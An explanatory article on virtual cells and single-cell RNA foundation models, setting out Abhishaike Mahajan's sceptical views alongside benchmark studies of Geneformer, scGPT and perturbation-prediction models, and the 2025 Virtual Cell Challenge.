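# Abhishaike Mahajan on virtual cells and single-cell foundation models

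## What virtual cells are and where Mahajan stands

A virtual cell is a computer model that learns from data how a living cell behaves, so that researchers can simulate how the cell would respond to a drug or the loss of a gene. Laboratories, technology companies and philanthropies are racing to build one, and most of them start from measurements of RNA in single cells. Abhishaike Mahajan, a machine-learning engineer who writes the newsletter *Owl Posting*, doesn't reject the whole idea, but he doubts that the usual approaches, which rely on ever more single-cell RNA data or on experiments with cancer cells kept growing in laboratory dishes, will predict much that matters for patients.

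### Genes, RNA and the single cell

A gene is a stretch of DNA, and about 20,000 human genes hold instructions for making proteins. Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, such as speeding up its chemistry, giving it its shape and carrying signals across its surface. To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene into RNA, a related but much shorter-lived molecule, and then assembles the protein by following the copy. Nearly every cell in the body carries all of these genes, and a liver cell differs from a neuron mainly in which ones it copies and how often. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about what kind of cell they have and what it is doing by counting its RNA copies.

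A cell's RNA provides a good deal of information about its proteins, but not everything. In a footnote to his essay *Joining Noetik* (2025), Mahajan put the connection between RNA and protein at around 40% to 60%, without naming the statistic. A cell can hold plenty of RNA for a protein but little of the protein itself, which matters because most drugs act on proteins.

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA in each cell separately. Technicians break a piece of tissue into loose cells, attach a chemical barcode to the RNA from each one, and read all the RNA together. Software then uses the barcodes to assign each molecule to its cell. The result is a large table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. Most entries are zero, partly because most genes are inactive in any given cell and partly because the method misses many of the molecules present. The procedure destroys the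 cell, so each row records only one moment. Breaking up the tissue also removes the information about which cells were next to each other. Spatial transcriptomics, a newer and more expensive method, keeps that information by counting RNA in place in a thin slice of tissue.

### Learning by filling in the blanks

Public collections now hold hundreds of millions of these rows. Hardly any come with a label that would be useful for training, such as whether the patient later responded to a drug. Single-cell foundation models avoid the need for such labels by using a method from language modelling, in which a network learns by predicting missing words.

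The training algorithm hides the values of some genes at random in one cell's profile, and the network predicts them from the visible ones. The algorithm measures the error, adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over millions of cells. If x_g is the true value for gene g and x̂_g the prediction, a simple version of the training minimises the sum of (x_g − x̂_g)² over the hidden genes, averaged over all cells. (Some models instead predict the genes one after another, as a chatbot produces words.) For example, if the visible part of a profile shows high counts for CD3D and CD3E, two genes that T cells need for their receptor, then CD3G, which belongs to the same receptor complex, is probably active too, and the haemoglobin genes are probably silent. A network that gets thousands of such predictions right has learned which genes are active together and in which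 kinds of cell.

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind language models. They treat each gene as a token, much as a language model treats a word or part of a word, and use self-attention to adjust the numbers for each gene based on all the others. The network can then summarise the whole cell as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar cells. Engineers reuse the embedding for other jobs, such as sorting cells into types. Ding (2026), in *The Landscape of Single-Cell Foundation Models*, defines these models as ones meant to learn representations that carry over to new tissues, conditions and types of measurement. The open problems Ding lists include the models' biological fidelity, ability to generalise, gains from scale and usefulness for predicting perturbations.

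The training task itself may be part of the problem. Naziri (2025), in *Foundation Models for Analyzing Single-Cell RNA Sequence data*, points out that most models hide genes uniformly at random, which suits the data poorly. Most of the values are zeros, so a random mask hides mostly zeros, and a network can do fairly well by predicting zero.

A deeper limit is that, even with perfect masks, filling in blanks teaches a network which genes vary together, not which gene drives which. If a third gene switches on both A and B, a network can predict B from A almost perfectly, yet disabling A in a real cell would leave B unchanged. People who want a virtual cell want it to predict the effect of disabling a gene.

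### The virtual cell, as defined and as hoped for

Biologists were simulating cells long before they began training transformers on cell data. Elliot Hershberg, a venture investor, tells the history in The Century of Biology's *What Are Virtual Cells?*. Markus Covert's group at Stanford published the first model of a whole cell in 2012, for *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with one of the smallest genomes known. Covert and two students spent two years collecting measurements from nearly a thousand papers. The group divided the cell's processes into 28 modules, each with its own mathematics. Each module ran separately for one simulated second before passing its results to the others. The model reproduced growth and division reasonably well. But by 2021 the corresponding model of the well-studied gut bacterium *E. coli* covered only 43% of its genes, and a human cell has several times as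 many genes as *E. coli*.

That is why learning the model from data is appealing. In March 2024 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, held a workshop for AI researchers and cell biologists. The discussions led to a perspective article in the journal *Cell* that December. *How to build the virtual cell with artificial intelligence* (2024) defines the virtual cell as "a learned simulator of cells and cellular systems under varying conditions". The conditions include disease, random fluctuation and deliberate perturbations, and the simulator has to work from molecules up to tissues, over time, and with any type of measurement. Bunne, Roohani and colleagues, who wrote the article, want it to represent any cell state in a common numerical form, predict how cells behave and why, and run simulated experiments that guide laboratory ones.

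In the proposed design, a single-cell foundation model pretrained on public data would turn a cell into an embedding. A second network, which Bunne and colleagues call a manipulator, would take that embedding and predict what it would become after a change such as a dose of a drug. A third, the decoder, would convert the predicted embedding into something a biologist can read, such as a cell type or a synthetic microscope image. The manipulator is the hard part because it has to be right about cause and effect, ideally for combinations of drugs and cells that nobody has tried.

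Disabling each of 20,000 human genes in turn is a large but feasible experiment. Disabling every pair would take almost 200 million experiments, even without varying the cell type or adding a drug. Bunne and colleagues hope that computation could search such large sets of possible experiments, stand in for cell types that are hard to grow, and infer expensive measurements from cheap ones. Steve Quake, then the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's head of science, said in *Ground Truths podcast with Eric Topol*, published by Biohub, a research institute the Initiative founded, that cell biology is 90% experiment and 10% computation and that AI can invert that balance. In TIME's *If AI Can Model Cells, Science Can Deliver Cures* (2026), the head of Biohub extended the hope to tissues, organs and potentially all of human biology.

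Some of this is no longer only a hope. On 1 December 2026 Google DeepMind and its collaborators presented CellGemma, a model built on more than 564 million single-cell profiles. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) used it to run virtual screens of the whole genome and of 15,000 compounds, then tested some of the best candidates in the laboratory. This is a small example of the intended use, in which researchers use a model to choose which candidates to test by experiment.

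People use the term "virtual cell" more loosely than the *Cell* definition suggests. Hershberg is enthusiastic about the field but grants that, at the highest level, the term is a buzzword for attracting excitement and funding. Sanjay Srivatsan of the Fred Hutch Cancer Center, who like Mahajan has doubts, is harsher and judges in *Virtual cells* that the term's catchiness has been more successful than any result so far.

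### Mahajan's work and his texts

In *AI After Drug Development*, an interview with Clara Collier for the magazine *Asterisk*, Mahajan describes a career across three stages of medicine. He spent two and a half years at Anthem, an American health insurer, where his team used health records to predict who would develop a chronic illness within two years. He also studied cause and effect there, asking which drug a particular diabetic should try second, which he says doctors choose largely on "vibes". All of this work concerned drugs already on the market. He then spent two and a half years at Dyno Therapeutics, which redesigns viruses to deliver gene therapies to the right organ. There he worked with models that predict and design protein structures, at the stage where companies test candidates in mice and monkeys. In mid-2025 he joined Noetik, a San Francisco company of just over 30 people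 at the time, which trains models on tumour samples from patients and hopes to predict who will respond to a cancer drug.

Mahajan started the newsletter *Owl Posting* in April 2024 for scientists, founders and investors rather than the general public. On its introductory page, *Welcome!*, he separates "Primers", which are mostly factual, from "Arguments", which he writes with "mildly more conviction than my actual opinion". One of his best-known statements about virtual cells comes with that warning, which matters for anyone who quotes him.

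He began writing about these models in spring 2024 with an essay on the lore behind single-cell RNA foundation models, one of the first things he published. In *Wet-lab innovations will lead the AI revolution in biology*, an Owl Posting essay dated 15 July 2024 and marked as an Argument, he wrote about biology more broadly. He argued that AlphaFold2, the protein-structure model, had succeeded by applying a clever method to decades of existing data, and that biology had nearly run out of such data. Single-cell models, he wrote, had used up most of the public supply within a year or two, "with little to show for it". He argued that the next advance would come from new ways of measuring. He wanted data that are complex, closely tied to physiology and possible to collect at scale, and he said spatial transcriptomics data were complex and closely tied to physiology but could not be collected at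 scale. The companies he praised for building on laboratory innovations included Dyno, his employer at the time.

That essay ends with the best case against its own position, starting with multimodality, the idea that existing datasets might yield far more if someone combined them. A year later, Mahajan held a version of this view himself. In *Joining Noetik*, from June 2025, he gives three beliefs that led him to the company. The first is that scaling up one type of biological data has disappointed, and the gains may come only from combining several types. The second is that too many companies build bespoke AI for problems that ordinary laboratory methods solve just as well. The third is that the biology that determines whether patients recover happens at a larger scale than the single molecule. He writes of the first, "I have no idea if this is actually true, but it feels true," and he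 acknowledges that the third resembles the thesis of systems biology, a field that has produced many papers and few drugs.

Owl Posting's *How do you use a virtual cell to do something actually useful?* followed on 20 September 2025. It collects three case studies of Noetik's model, OCTO-VC, that Mahajan first wrote for the company's blog, and it most fully states his objection that nearly all virtual cells are models of cancer cell lines and not of human tissue. Mahajan works at Noetik, where writing is part of his job, and the company makes money if drugmakers come to believe that data from patients' tumours are worth more than data from cell lines. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but it does make him an interested party when he reports how well OCTO-VC performs.

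In January 2026, Mahajan (2026) used *A 2026 look at three bio-ML opinions I had in 2024* to revisit the predictions in his wet-lab essay and in two others, on chemical synthesis and on simulating the motion of molecules. He writes that he sees nothing wrong with quietly dropping failed predictions, and that he returned to these only because doing so forces him to work out what has changed since he last covered the subject. He found his thesis about molecular simulation somewhat accurate but "too absolutist". The *Asterisk* interview followed early that year and was about clinical trials, which he regards as the real bottleneck in drug development. No *Owl Posting* post from then until late April 2026 has virtual cells in its title.

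### A sceptic coming round

Mahajan states his position most clearly in *Joining Noetik*, where he explains why he is going to work on something that people call a virtual cell. He writes that the concept has understandably become "somewhat of a meme", an expensive way to make something that looks impressive but "seemingly has little practical clinical value". He says he empathises with this view but is "increasingly coming around to the idea" that virtual cells are a useful abstraction for work like Noetik's. He suggests that readers who dislike the term "virtual cell" can call it a foundation model of tumour microenvironments, meaning the mixture of cancer cells, immune cells and other tissue that makes up a tumour.

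The concession is limited, because a useful abstraction is only a helpful way of thinking about a model, and a model can deserve the name without having helped a single patient. OCTO-VC is also much narrower than the model described in the *Cell* article. According to Owl Posting, it predicts one cell's RNA profile from those of a few neighbours, which is the same fill-in-the-blank exercise with a whole cell as the blank. It is trained on RNA measurements from surgically removed tumours, so it covers one type of measurement at one moment. Mahajan has roughly this kind of model in mind when he defends virtual cells.

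Mahajan expects such a model to offer "directional hypotheses where none previously existed", not to be right all the time or even three times in four. He admits that this is very hard to benchmark. His hope is modest but also convenient, because a model that only has to suggest ideas is hard to prove useless. His position is easier to challenge in the interview, where the measure is better drugs. There he says of machine learning at the clinical stage, his own line of work, that it is "not obviously true that any of it has borne fruit yet".

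Mahajan does not dismiss the approaches he criticises. He allows that models of cell lines may well help with early research, since it relies on cell lines anyway. In *Joining Noetik*, he argues that the field has misapplied scale by collecting more and more of a single type of data and expecting the results that language models got from more text. He gives single-cell RNA as the worst example.

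## Models trained on public single-cell data

### The argument from data

In his 2024 wet-lab essay on Owl Posting, Mahajan argues that machine learning can transform an area of biology only when there is a large body of data that nobody has yet trained on. He thinks many people wrongly concluded from AlphaFold2 that machine learning could transform the rest of biology on its own. AlphaFold3 reused largely the same protein structures and improved on AlphaFold2, but did not make a comparable leap. DNA language models had plenty of data but brought no outsized benefit, and he saw single-cell models going the same way.

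Mahajan wants data that is complex, closely tied to physiology and possible to collect at scale. Protein sequences, protein structures, genomes and RNA profiles meet all three requirements, but he considers them "mined to death". Protein interactions and measurements inside living animals, such as spatial transcriptomics, are still hard to collect at scale. He proposes tying each experiment to a DNA tag, because sequencing machines read DNA cheaply and in enormous quantities. He grants that no company doing this has been massively successful yet.

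The argument mixes two claims that are in some tension, that public data are running out and that more of the same data wouldn't help much anyway. Mahajan cites replications of AlphaFold2 that reached nearly the same accuracy with 1% of its training data, and if that is right, a shortage of protein structures wasn't holding the model back. For single cells, the claim that data are running out has also held up poorly, though the claim that more of the same wouldn't help much has held up better. The best-known early model used about 30 million cells in 2021, and by April 2026 one training set had 350 million cells from 16 species, according to Lab's *Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), a research note from Korea University.

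### Geneformer and scGPT without further training

Geneformer and scGPT are two popular single-cell foundation models. Both learn by filling in hidden genes, but they represent a cell differently. Geneformer receives a list of genes, ranked by how active each is compared with its usual level, and predicts which gene belongs at a hidden rank. scGPT receives each gene's activity, sorted into one of 50 bins, and predicts the bin for a hidden gene. The original Geneformer trained on 27.4 million human cells and the largest scGPT on 33 million.

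Developers had mostly demonstrated such models after fine-tuning, which is extra training on labelled examples of the task. Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025) tested the two without fine-tuning, known as zero-shot use, in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*. A biologist exploring a new tissue may not know which cell types it contains, and so have no labels to fine-tune on. Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Rosenfield, Lu and colleagues warn in a plain-language account of the work, *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of foundation models in single-cell biology*, that a bigger network sometimes captures information useful for a task by chance, without having learned the biology.

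The team used five human datasets: one from the pancreas, two from blood, an atlas of immune cells and an atlas of many organs. One task was to give cells of the same type similar embeddings. The main score averages three measures. The first is (b − a)/max(a, b), rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where a is a cell's distance to cells of its own type and b is its distance to cells of another type. The other two compare automatically found clusters with the known cell types. A second task was batch integration, which removes differences caused by the laboratory or machine while keeping the biological ones.

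The simplest baseline used the values of the 2,000 genes that varied most across the dataset as the embedding. The other two were scVI, a neural network much lighter than the foundation models, and Harmony, a statistical method for aligning batches. All three beat both foundation models at separating cell types overall, although scGPT did best on one set of blood cells. Geneformer came last on batch integration, and batch effects explained more of the variation in its embeddings than in the original data. scGPT beat scVI and Harmony on the two datasets that combined technical differences with differences between donors, but both datasets were in its pretraining data.

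The comparison was uneven, since scVI and Harmony were trained on the test datasets and given batch labels. Kedzierska and colleagues defend this as realistic, because laboratories can train a light model more easily than they can fine-tune a heavy one. The foundation models also lost to a baseline of 2,000 unprocessed genes, which requires no training, so the uneven comparison can't explain that loss.

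They then tested whether the models had learned even their own training task. Reproducing the values should have been easy for scGPT when every gene was visible. Without using its cell embedding, it predicted roughly the average bin for every gene, and its error was worse than guessing the mean. Geneformer's predicted rankings had a median correlation of 0.56 with the true ones.

Geneformer's developers replied with their own test. In *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) hid 15% of the genes in cells the model had not trained on. Guessing the most common gene at each rank was almost never right, and a new Geneformer trained on only a tenth of their data did significantly better. This is good evidence that the network learns relationships between genes, but a network can learn them and still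 summarize the cell poorly.

Some defenders of these models go further and argue that embeddings and filled-in genes reveal only a small part of what the networks have learned. The inner layers may represent pathways that never affect a cell-type score. When Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues removed GATA4, a gene linked to congenital heart disease, from the profiles of heart muscle cells, the genes it directly controls shifted more in the model than genes it doesn't control. This is suggestive, though a network could produce the same result by learning only which genes tend to be active together. Labels can also bring out information that zero-shot tests miss. *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking* found that zero-shot embeddings rarely beat a standard analysis of 2,000 variable genes, yet with a single labelled cell per type, many of the models outperformed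 raw gene expression, which could be an advantage for rare cell types.

### Where more cells stop helping

Kedzierska and colleagues also compared an untrained scGPT with versions pretrained on 814,000 kidney cells, 10.3 million blood and bone marrow cells, and 33 million cells from across the body. Pretraining helped, but the version trained on the most cells did slightly worse than the blood version, even on other tissues. The datasets differed in tissue as well as size, so this only hints that adding more data may not help.

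DenAdel, Hughes and colleagues (2026), two of whom had worked on the zero-shot study, followed it up in *Evaluating the role of pretraining dataset size and diversity* with 400 models and 6,400 experiments. Using a corpus of 22.2 million cells, they varied the size and diversity of the pretraining data and tested the models both zero-shot and after fine-tuning. Performance tended to level off at a fraction of the size of current training sets, some of which exceed 100 million cells. They found no clear scaling law for data like the one seen in language models, where performance improves predictably as the amount of data grows.

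In *Assessing scale and predictive diversity in models for single-cell transcriptomics*, Chen, Schmidt and Henao (2026) trained Geneformer on datasets ranging from 10,000 to 30 million cells. Its accuracy on hidden genes flattened beyond about 1 million cells.

Perhaps the networks were just too small to benefit from more cells. Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026), in *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*, make this case with a formula from language-model research. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of cells processed in training, the training error is

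L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the error that remains however large N and D become. Adding cells shrinks only the last term. With N fixed, the curve must flatten, even if a larger network could still profit from the extra data. The three researchers trained networks of 1.3 million to 83.9 million parameters on 38 million to 362 million cells and fitted the formula to 22 results. They got E = 2.90, α = 0.81 and β = 0.57, and the formula predicted four further runs to within 0.5%.

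Training error falls with more cells, but the fitted constants (A is about 20,500 and B about 4,280) make it doubtful that network size explains DenAdel's plateau. Even for the smallest network, the data term stays larger than the size term until training has processed about 32 million cells, more than DenAdel's whole corpus contains. This check is rough because the constants belong to one architecture and D counts a cell again each time training repeats it. The constants also imply that further gains would be small. Going from 38 million to 362 million cells lowers the error by about 0.15, and another tenfold increase would lower it by only about 0.04.

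Sharipov and colleagues make no claim about downstream tasks, and one of their observations is a reason for caution. While the error on the broad atlas kept falling, the error on untreated cells from a perturbation benchmark dropped early, then rose for the rest of training and ended higher than it began. This happened at every network size and amount of data they tested.

### Why the gains level off

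If network size isn't the main reason test scores stay flat as the number of cells grows, the data may be redundant or noisy, the training task may be poor, or the tests may be too weak to detect improvement. Each would produce the same flat curve, so DenAdel's result can't distinguish between them, but other experiments partly can.

Chen, Schmidt and Henao trained models on 1 million cells drawn at random from the full 30 million. These models matched or beat their other models at predicting hidden genes, which is decent evidence that most of the remaining cells were redundant. But the random sample kept much of the full set's variety, so a million cells from a handful of studies might not do as well. The researchers also acknowledge that their sampling may have favoured the smaller sets.

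*A measurement noise scaling law for cellular representation learning* (2025) compares 1,670 models of gene expression, biological sequences and images, and finds that performance improves logarithmically as measurements get cleaner. Single-cell RNA models were sensitive to noise, while protein-sequence models were not. Capturing more RNA molecules from each cell might therefore improve single-cell models even when adding more cells does not. That would be the kind of laboratory advance Mahajan favours, though it would improve an existing type of data rather than add a new one.

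The cleanest evidence on the training task comes from *BMFM-RNA* (Danziger, Dandala and colleagues, 2025), which compared two networks of the same size trained on the same 1% of a public atlas. One filled in hidden genes, the usual method, while the other reconstructed the entire cell from a single embedding. The usual method had the lower reconstruction error, 0.65 against 0.90, but its embeddings did worse on everything the team measured. In identifying cell types, it scored 0.128 lower on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers suspect that a network can fill in a hidden gene from a few correlated genes without summarising the cell.

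A better task did not remove every limit. Each network could predict the activity of fewer than 2% of genes better than a plain average could, and largely the same gene families were easy or hard to predict in both. For instance, some genes respond to the stress of breaking up the tissue, and their levels can't be inferred from the rest of the profile. Danziger and colleagues consider this limit a property of the data.

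Chen, Schmidt and Henao come closest to testing data and task together. Geneformer can predict the same gene at several hidden ranks, although each gene appears only once in a real cell's list. They changed the training to discourage such repeats. Accuracy rose, so the flawed task had been holding it down, but a model trained on a million cells still did as well as one trained on 30 million.

Weak tests are the hardest explanation to rule out. Sorting cells into well-known types is a poor test of a large model if raw expression data from 2,000 genes is already enough to do it well. Harder tests might show gains that the usual ones miss, and some did in 2026.

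### Where scale did help

Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues assembled about 104 million human cells, removing duplicates of studies that appeared in more than one database, and trained successively larger versions of Geneformer. Error on held-out cells fell steadily as parameter count grew. They then tested the models on four harder tasks, such as identifying which genes a particular regulatory protein controls. The original model, with 10 million parameters, needed fine-tuning to beat conventional classifiers. A version with 104 million parameters needed only a few examples, and one with 316 million beat them on all four tasks zero-shot.

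The largest version also distinguished 159 combinations of tissue and cell type better than the most variable genes did. This reverses the earlier zero-shot result, but both the model and the test had changed. Kedzierska and colleagues looked at how cells clustered on their own, whereas this test trained a classifier to identify the types from the embeddings, and a classifier can use information that clustering misses.

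The 2021 and 2026 models differ in parameters, data and the number of genes they accept per cell, so nobody can credit the improvement to extra cells alone. The versions with 104 million and 316 million parameters trained on the same corpus, the smaller for three passes and the larger for one, so the larger network is the more likely reason for the gain between them. *EVA* (2026), which describes a model of the immune system, similarly reports no plateau up to 300 million parameters, and gains that carried over to downstream tasks. The model's developers used the same data for every network size. They think scaling may work only with carefully chosen data, which in their case came from several species and measurement technologies.

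These results count against Mahajan's 2025 claim that biology models from 2021 and 2022 were still decently competitive with new ones. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis*, which covers eleven models and 29 datasets, partly supports him. It puts both scGPT and Geneformer in its top three, though the ranking also counts ease of use. Larger networks trained on varied data still seem worth having, but the case for adding more cells of the same kind remains weak.

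### More types of data, or better use of the old

In *Joining Noetik*, Mahajan prefers several types of data because he thinks one layer of biology reveals little about the others, so a network trained only on genomes or only on proteins learns little about the rest. The benchmark that found an advantage with one labelled cell per type gives this some support, since none of its models, most of them trained on ordinary single-cell RNA, transferred reliably to spatial data from very different platforms. None of the scaling studies above tested the idea directly by holding the number of cells fixed and adding protein or image measurements to see whether the plateau moves.

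In 2024, Mahajan listed the best objections to his own thesis and conceded that adding modalities does not always require new laboratory methods. AlphaFold3 gained a lot from adding chemical structures and RNA to its protein data, and some single-cell models improved when their developers described each gene with an embedding from a protein model. Another objection was that existing datasets may need repair more than replacement. His example was the poor state of benchmarks for drug-like molecules, but single-cell collections also have problems, such as the duplicates that Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues had to remove.

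He thought the best objection came from preference optimization, in which developers adjust a pretrained model towards outputs that people prefer or that do better in experiments. It had already improved the design of antibodies and of more stable proteins. If it worked as well elsewhere, existing biology models might be far more capable than they appear. Danziger and colleagues tried a similar but simpler approach, adding cell-type labels to the training. This raised the F1 score of the network that filled in hidden genes by 0.129, nearly closing the gap with the rival model, without any new kind of measurement.

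## Predicting the effect of gene knockouts and drugs

### Cell lines and patients

Single-cell atlases mostly record undisturbed cells, but a network needs data from disturbed cells to learn what a drug or a disabled gene does. Most of that data comes from cell lines. One of the most widely used, K562, descends from a single patient's leukaemia and grows indefinitely in a dish. According to *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, current methods are best suited to such lines and have limited use in cells fresh from the body or in living tissue.

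In his September 2025 essay on Owl Posting, Mahajan grants that cancer cell lines are convenient and "infinitely malleable" but objects that they are far from the complexity of human tissue. Working out what a result in a cell line means for a drug is then "usually another hard problem", and he thinks this partly explains why there are so few clear examples of anyone putting a virtual cell to use. He still accepts that such models can help in early research.

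Choosing a drug with a virtual cell requires predicting what the drug would do to cells in a dish and whether a patient's tumour would react the same way. Mahajan's objection is about the second prediction. His essay doesn't examine how well the models predict the response of cells in a dish. The evidence on that comes from other researchers, many of whom build such models.

### More combinations than experiments

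In the standard experiment, Perturb-seq, technicians use CRISPR, a tool for targeting chosen genes, to alter different genes in different cells of one large population. They then sequence each cell's RNA and identify which gene they altered. Most of the datasets below use CRISPRi, which reduces a gene's activity without removing the gene (a knockdown rather than a knockout). A variant called CRISPRa increases it.

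One such experiment can cover every human gene individually, but not all of the roughly 200 million gene pairs. Testing every pair in 50 cell lines at three points in time would take 30 billion measurements. Drug experiments also have to account for dose. A thousand drugs make 499,500 pairs, and testing those pairs with three doses of each drug in 50 cell lines would take about 225 million measurements.

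Tahoe-100M, a drug dataset of about 100 million cells, covers 50 cancer cell lines and 1,100 treatments. That makes 55,000 conditions, a tiny fraction of those possible, with about 1,800 cells each. *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025), by Turbine, a Hungarian company that builds simulated cells, argues that the 1,800 cells in a condition are so alike that they amount to a single data point. Turbine estimates that all the useful RNA data of this kind comes to about half a million such points. Turbine's argument fits Mahajan's complaint about collecting more and more of the same data.

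The datasets grew quickly in 2026. Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, launched a Billion Cell Atlas of CRISPR perturbations in more than 200 disease-related cell lines, and the drug company Xaira trained a model called X-Cell on more than 37 million cells. A billion cells spread evenly over 20,000 genes in 200 cell lines would give 250 cells per gene in each line, which could cover single genes but nowhere near all pairs. In October, Biohub announced in *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) that it, governments and companies were committing $1.8 billion to open data for such models. Some sceptics of today's models expect such data to help. The blogger ekernf01, whose *Some references on genomic foundation models* lists eight studies in which simple methods matched or beat RNA foundation models, is optimistic in the long run, given orders of magnitude more perturbations.

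### Two baselines and a four-gene example

Researchers usually average the cells that received the same perturbation into one profile, y, of log expression values. Write y₀ for the average profile of untreated cells. The first main baseline predicts the same thing for every new perturbation, namely the average over the N perturbations in the training data:

ŷ = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

The second is for double perturbations. It adds the separate effects of genes A and B:

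ŷ_AB = y_A + y_B − y₀

Because the values are logarithms, adding effects multiplies proportions. If A and B each halve the RNA of a third gene, this baseline predicts a quarter of the normal amount. Neither baseline uses any biological information beyond the measurements it averages or adds.

How well a model compares with them depends heavily on the metric. Suppose a cell has four genes with untreated values of 10, 7, 4 and 1, and a knockdown changes them to 10, 6, 5 and 1. The true change is (0, −1, +1, 0). The table shows scores for four predictions of this change.

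| Prediction | Predicted change | Correlation, raw expression | Correlation, change only | Distance from truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change at all | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.98 | undefined | 1.41 |
| Average of other knockdowns | (0, −0.5, +0.5, +0.4) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Every change backwards | (0, +1, −1, 0) | 0.92 | −1.00 | 2.83 |
| Right pattern, five times too large | (0, −5, +5, 0) | 0.72 | 1.00 | 5.66 |

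On raw expression, a model that gets every change backwards still scores 0.92, because the first gene is always far more active than the fourth and any sensible prediction reproduces that difference. Pearson delta corrects for this by subtracting the untreated profile first. It is a harder test, but it ignores the size of the changes, so the prediction that is five times too large gets a perfect score. The average also scores well whenever different knockdowns cause similar responses, such as a general stress response.

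### Deep networks against averages and sums

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested seven deep-learning models. Five were single-cell foundation models, including scGPT, Geneformer and scFoundation. The other two, GEARS and CPA, were designed for perturbations. The first test used K562 cells in which an earlier team had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. They fine-tuned the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then measured the distance between predicted and measured expression on the other 62 pairs, for the 1,000 most active genes. They repeated this with five random splits. Every model had a substantially larger error than simply adding the two single-gene effects.

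Adding the effects of two single perturbations can't predict an interaction between them, though, and interactions are the main reason to test pairs. Among 124,000 possible cases, the team found 5,035 in which a gene's response to a pair differed clearly from the sum. None of the networks found these cases better than a baseline that predicts no change. That baseline can find some of them because predicting no change where both single effects are large implies that the two partly cancel. The networks rarely predicted that two perturbations would reinforce each other, and were usually wrong when they did. For most genes, scGPT gave the same prediction whatever the perturbation.

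The second test asked about single genes that the models had never seen perturbed, using K562 cells and RPE1, a line of retinal cells. No network consistently beat the training average, or a linear model of the form

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

where b is the training average, G describes each measured gene with a few numbers, P does the same for each perturbed gene, and W is a small table of weights fitted to the data. One method did beat all the others consistently. It was the same linear model, with P taken from the effects that the same perturbations had produced in the other cell line. Pretraining on atlases of undisturbed cells helped only a little, while pretraining on perturbations helped clearly.

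The team had asked the models' developers to check its code, so careless use of the models is a less likely explanation. But the team used only four datasets and kept perturbations that might not have altered their target.

Csendes, Sanz and colleagues at Turbine reached much the same result with Pearson delta in *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction* (2025). They added a random forest, an older method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, and represented each perturbed gene by its entries in Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do.

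| Method | Adamson (K562) | Norman (K562) | Replogle (K562) | Replogle (RPE1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training average | 0.711 | 0.557 | 0.373 | 0.628 |
| scGPT | 0.641 | 0.554 | 0.327 | 0.596 |
| scFoundation | 0.552 | 0.459 | 0.269 | 0.471 |
| Random forest, scGPT embeddings | 0.727 | 0.583 | 0.421 | 0.635 |
| Random forest, Gene Ontology | 0.739 | 0.586 | 0.480 | 0.648 |

On raw expression, all the methods scored above 0.95, as the toy example would suggest. scGPT beat the average on the 20 genes that changed most, but those often included the perturbed gene itself, whose direction of change is known in advance. scGPT's score dropped once the team removed that gene. The fourth row shows that scGPT's embeddings of genes contain useful information that the model fails to use in its own predictions.

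The datasets were also smaller than they look. Adamson has about 69,000 cells but only 87 perturbations. Nearly all of them target one system for handling proteins, and the typical correlation between the effects of two perturbations is 0.66, so predicting the average is bound to work well. In Replogle's K562 data the typical correlation is 0.12, which makes that dataset the best of the four for telling good models from bad. Both foundation models still did worse there than predicting the average.

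### The Virtual Cell Challenge of 2025

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, ran a public contest on this problem with a top prize of $100,000. For the first round, it reduced the activity of 300 genes, one at a time, in about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells from the H1 line. Contestants received the results for 150 genes and had to predict the rest. Predictions for 50 genes were scored on a public leaderboard, and those for the last 100 decided the final ranking. More than 1,200 teams submitted results. H1 isn't a cancer line, which answers part of Mahajan's objection, although stem cells in a dish are hardly closer to a patient's tumour than cancer lines are.

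Arc used three metrics. Mean absolute error measured accuracy gene by gene. A discrimination score asked whether the predicted effect of a knockdown was closer to its own true effect than to those of other knockdowns. The third metric checked how many of the genes that really changed were on the model's list. For each metric s, a team received

max(0, (s − s_base) / (s_perfect − s_base))

where s_base is the score of the training average, and the final mark was the mean of the three.

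The floor at zero distorted the contest. Hardly any team could beat the average on absolute error, and once a team did worse than the average, a larger error didn't lower its score further. Exaggeration could also help with discrimination. One contestant, Lapierre, shows why with made-up numbers in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*. If a knockdown truly raises a gene by 1 and a rival knockdown raises it by 0.1, then a prediction of 10 is 0.9 closer to the right answer than to the wrong one, just as a prediction of 1 is. A cautious prediction of 0.55 is equally far from both. Teams therefore inflated their numbers. The winner's absolute error was more than 37 times that of the average, and the other teams in the top ten had even larger errors. Without the floor, the winner would have scored about −36 on absolute error, and about −11 overall even with perfect marks on the other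 two metrics.

The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined an improved version of scFoundation, embeddings from a protein model, and plain statistics such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the team found that purely AI-based approaches "did not consistently outperform statistical baselines" on two of the metrics. Second place went to a simple network trained on averaged profiles, and third place went to a statistical method that combined results from other cell lines.

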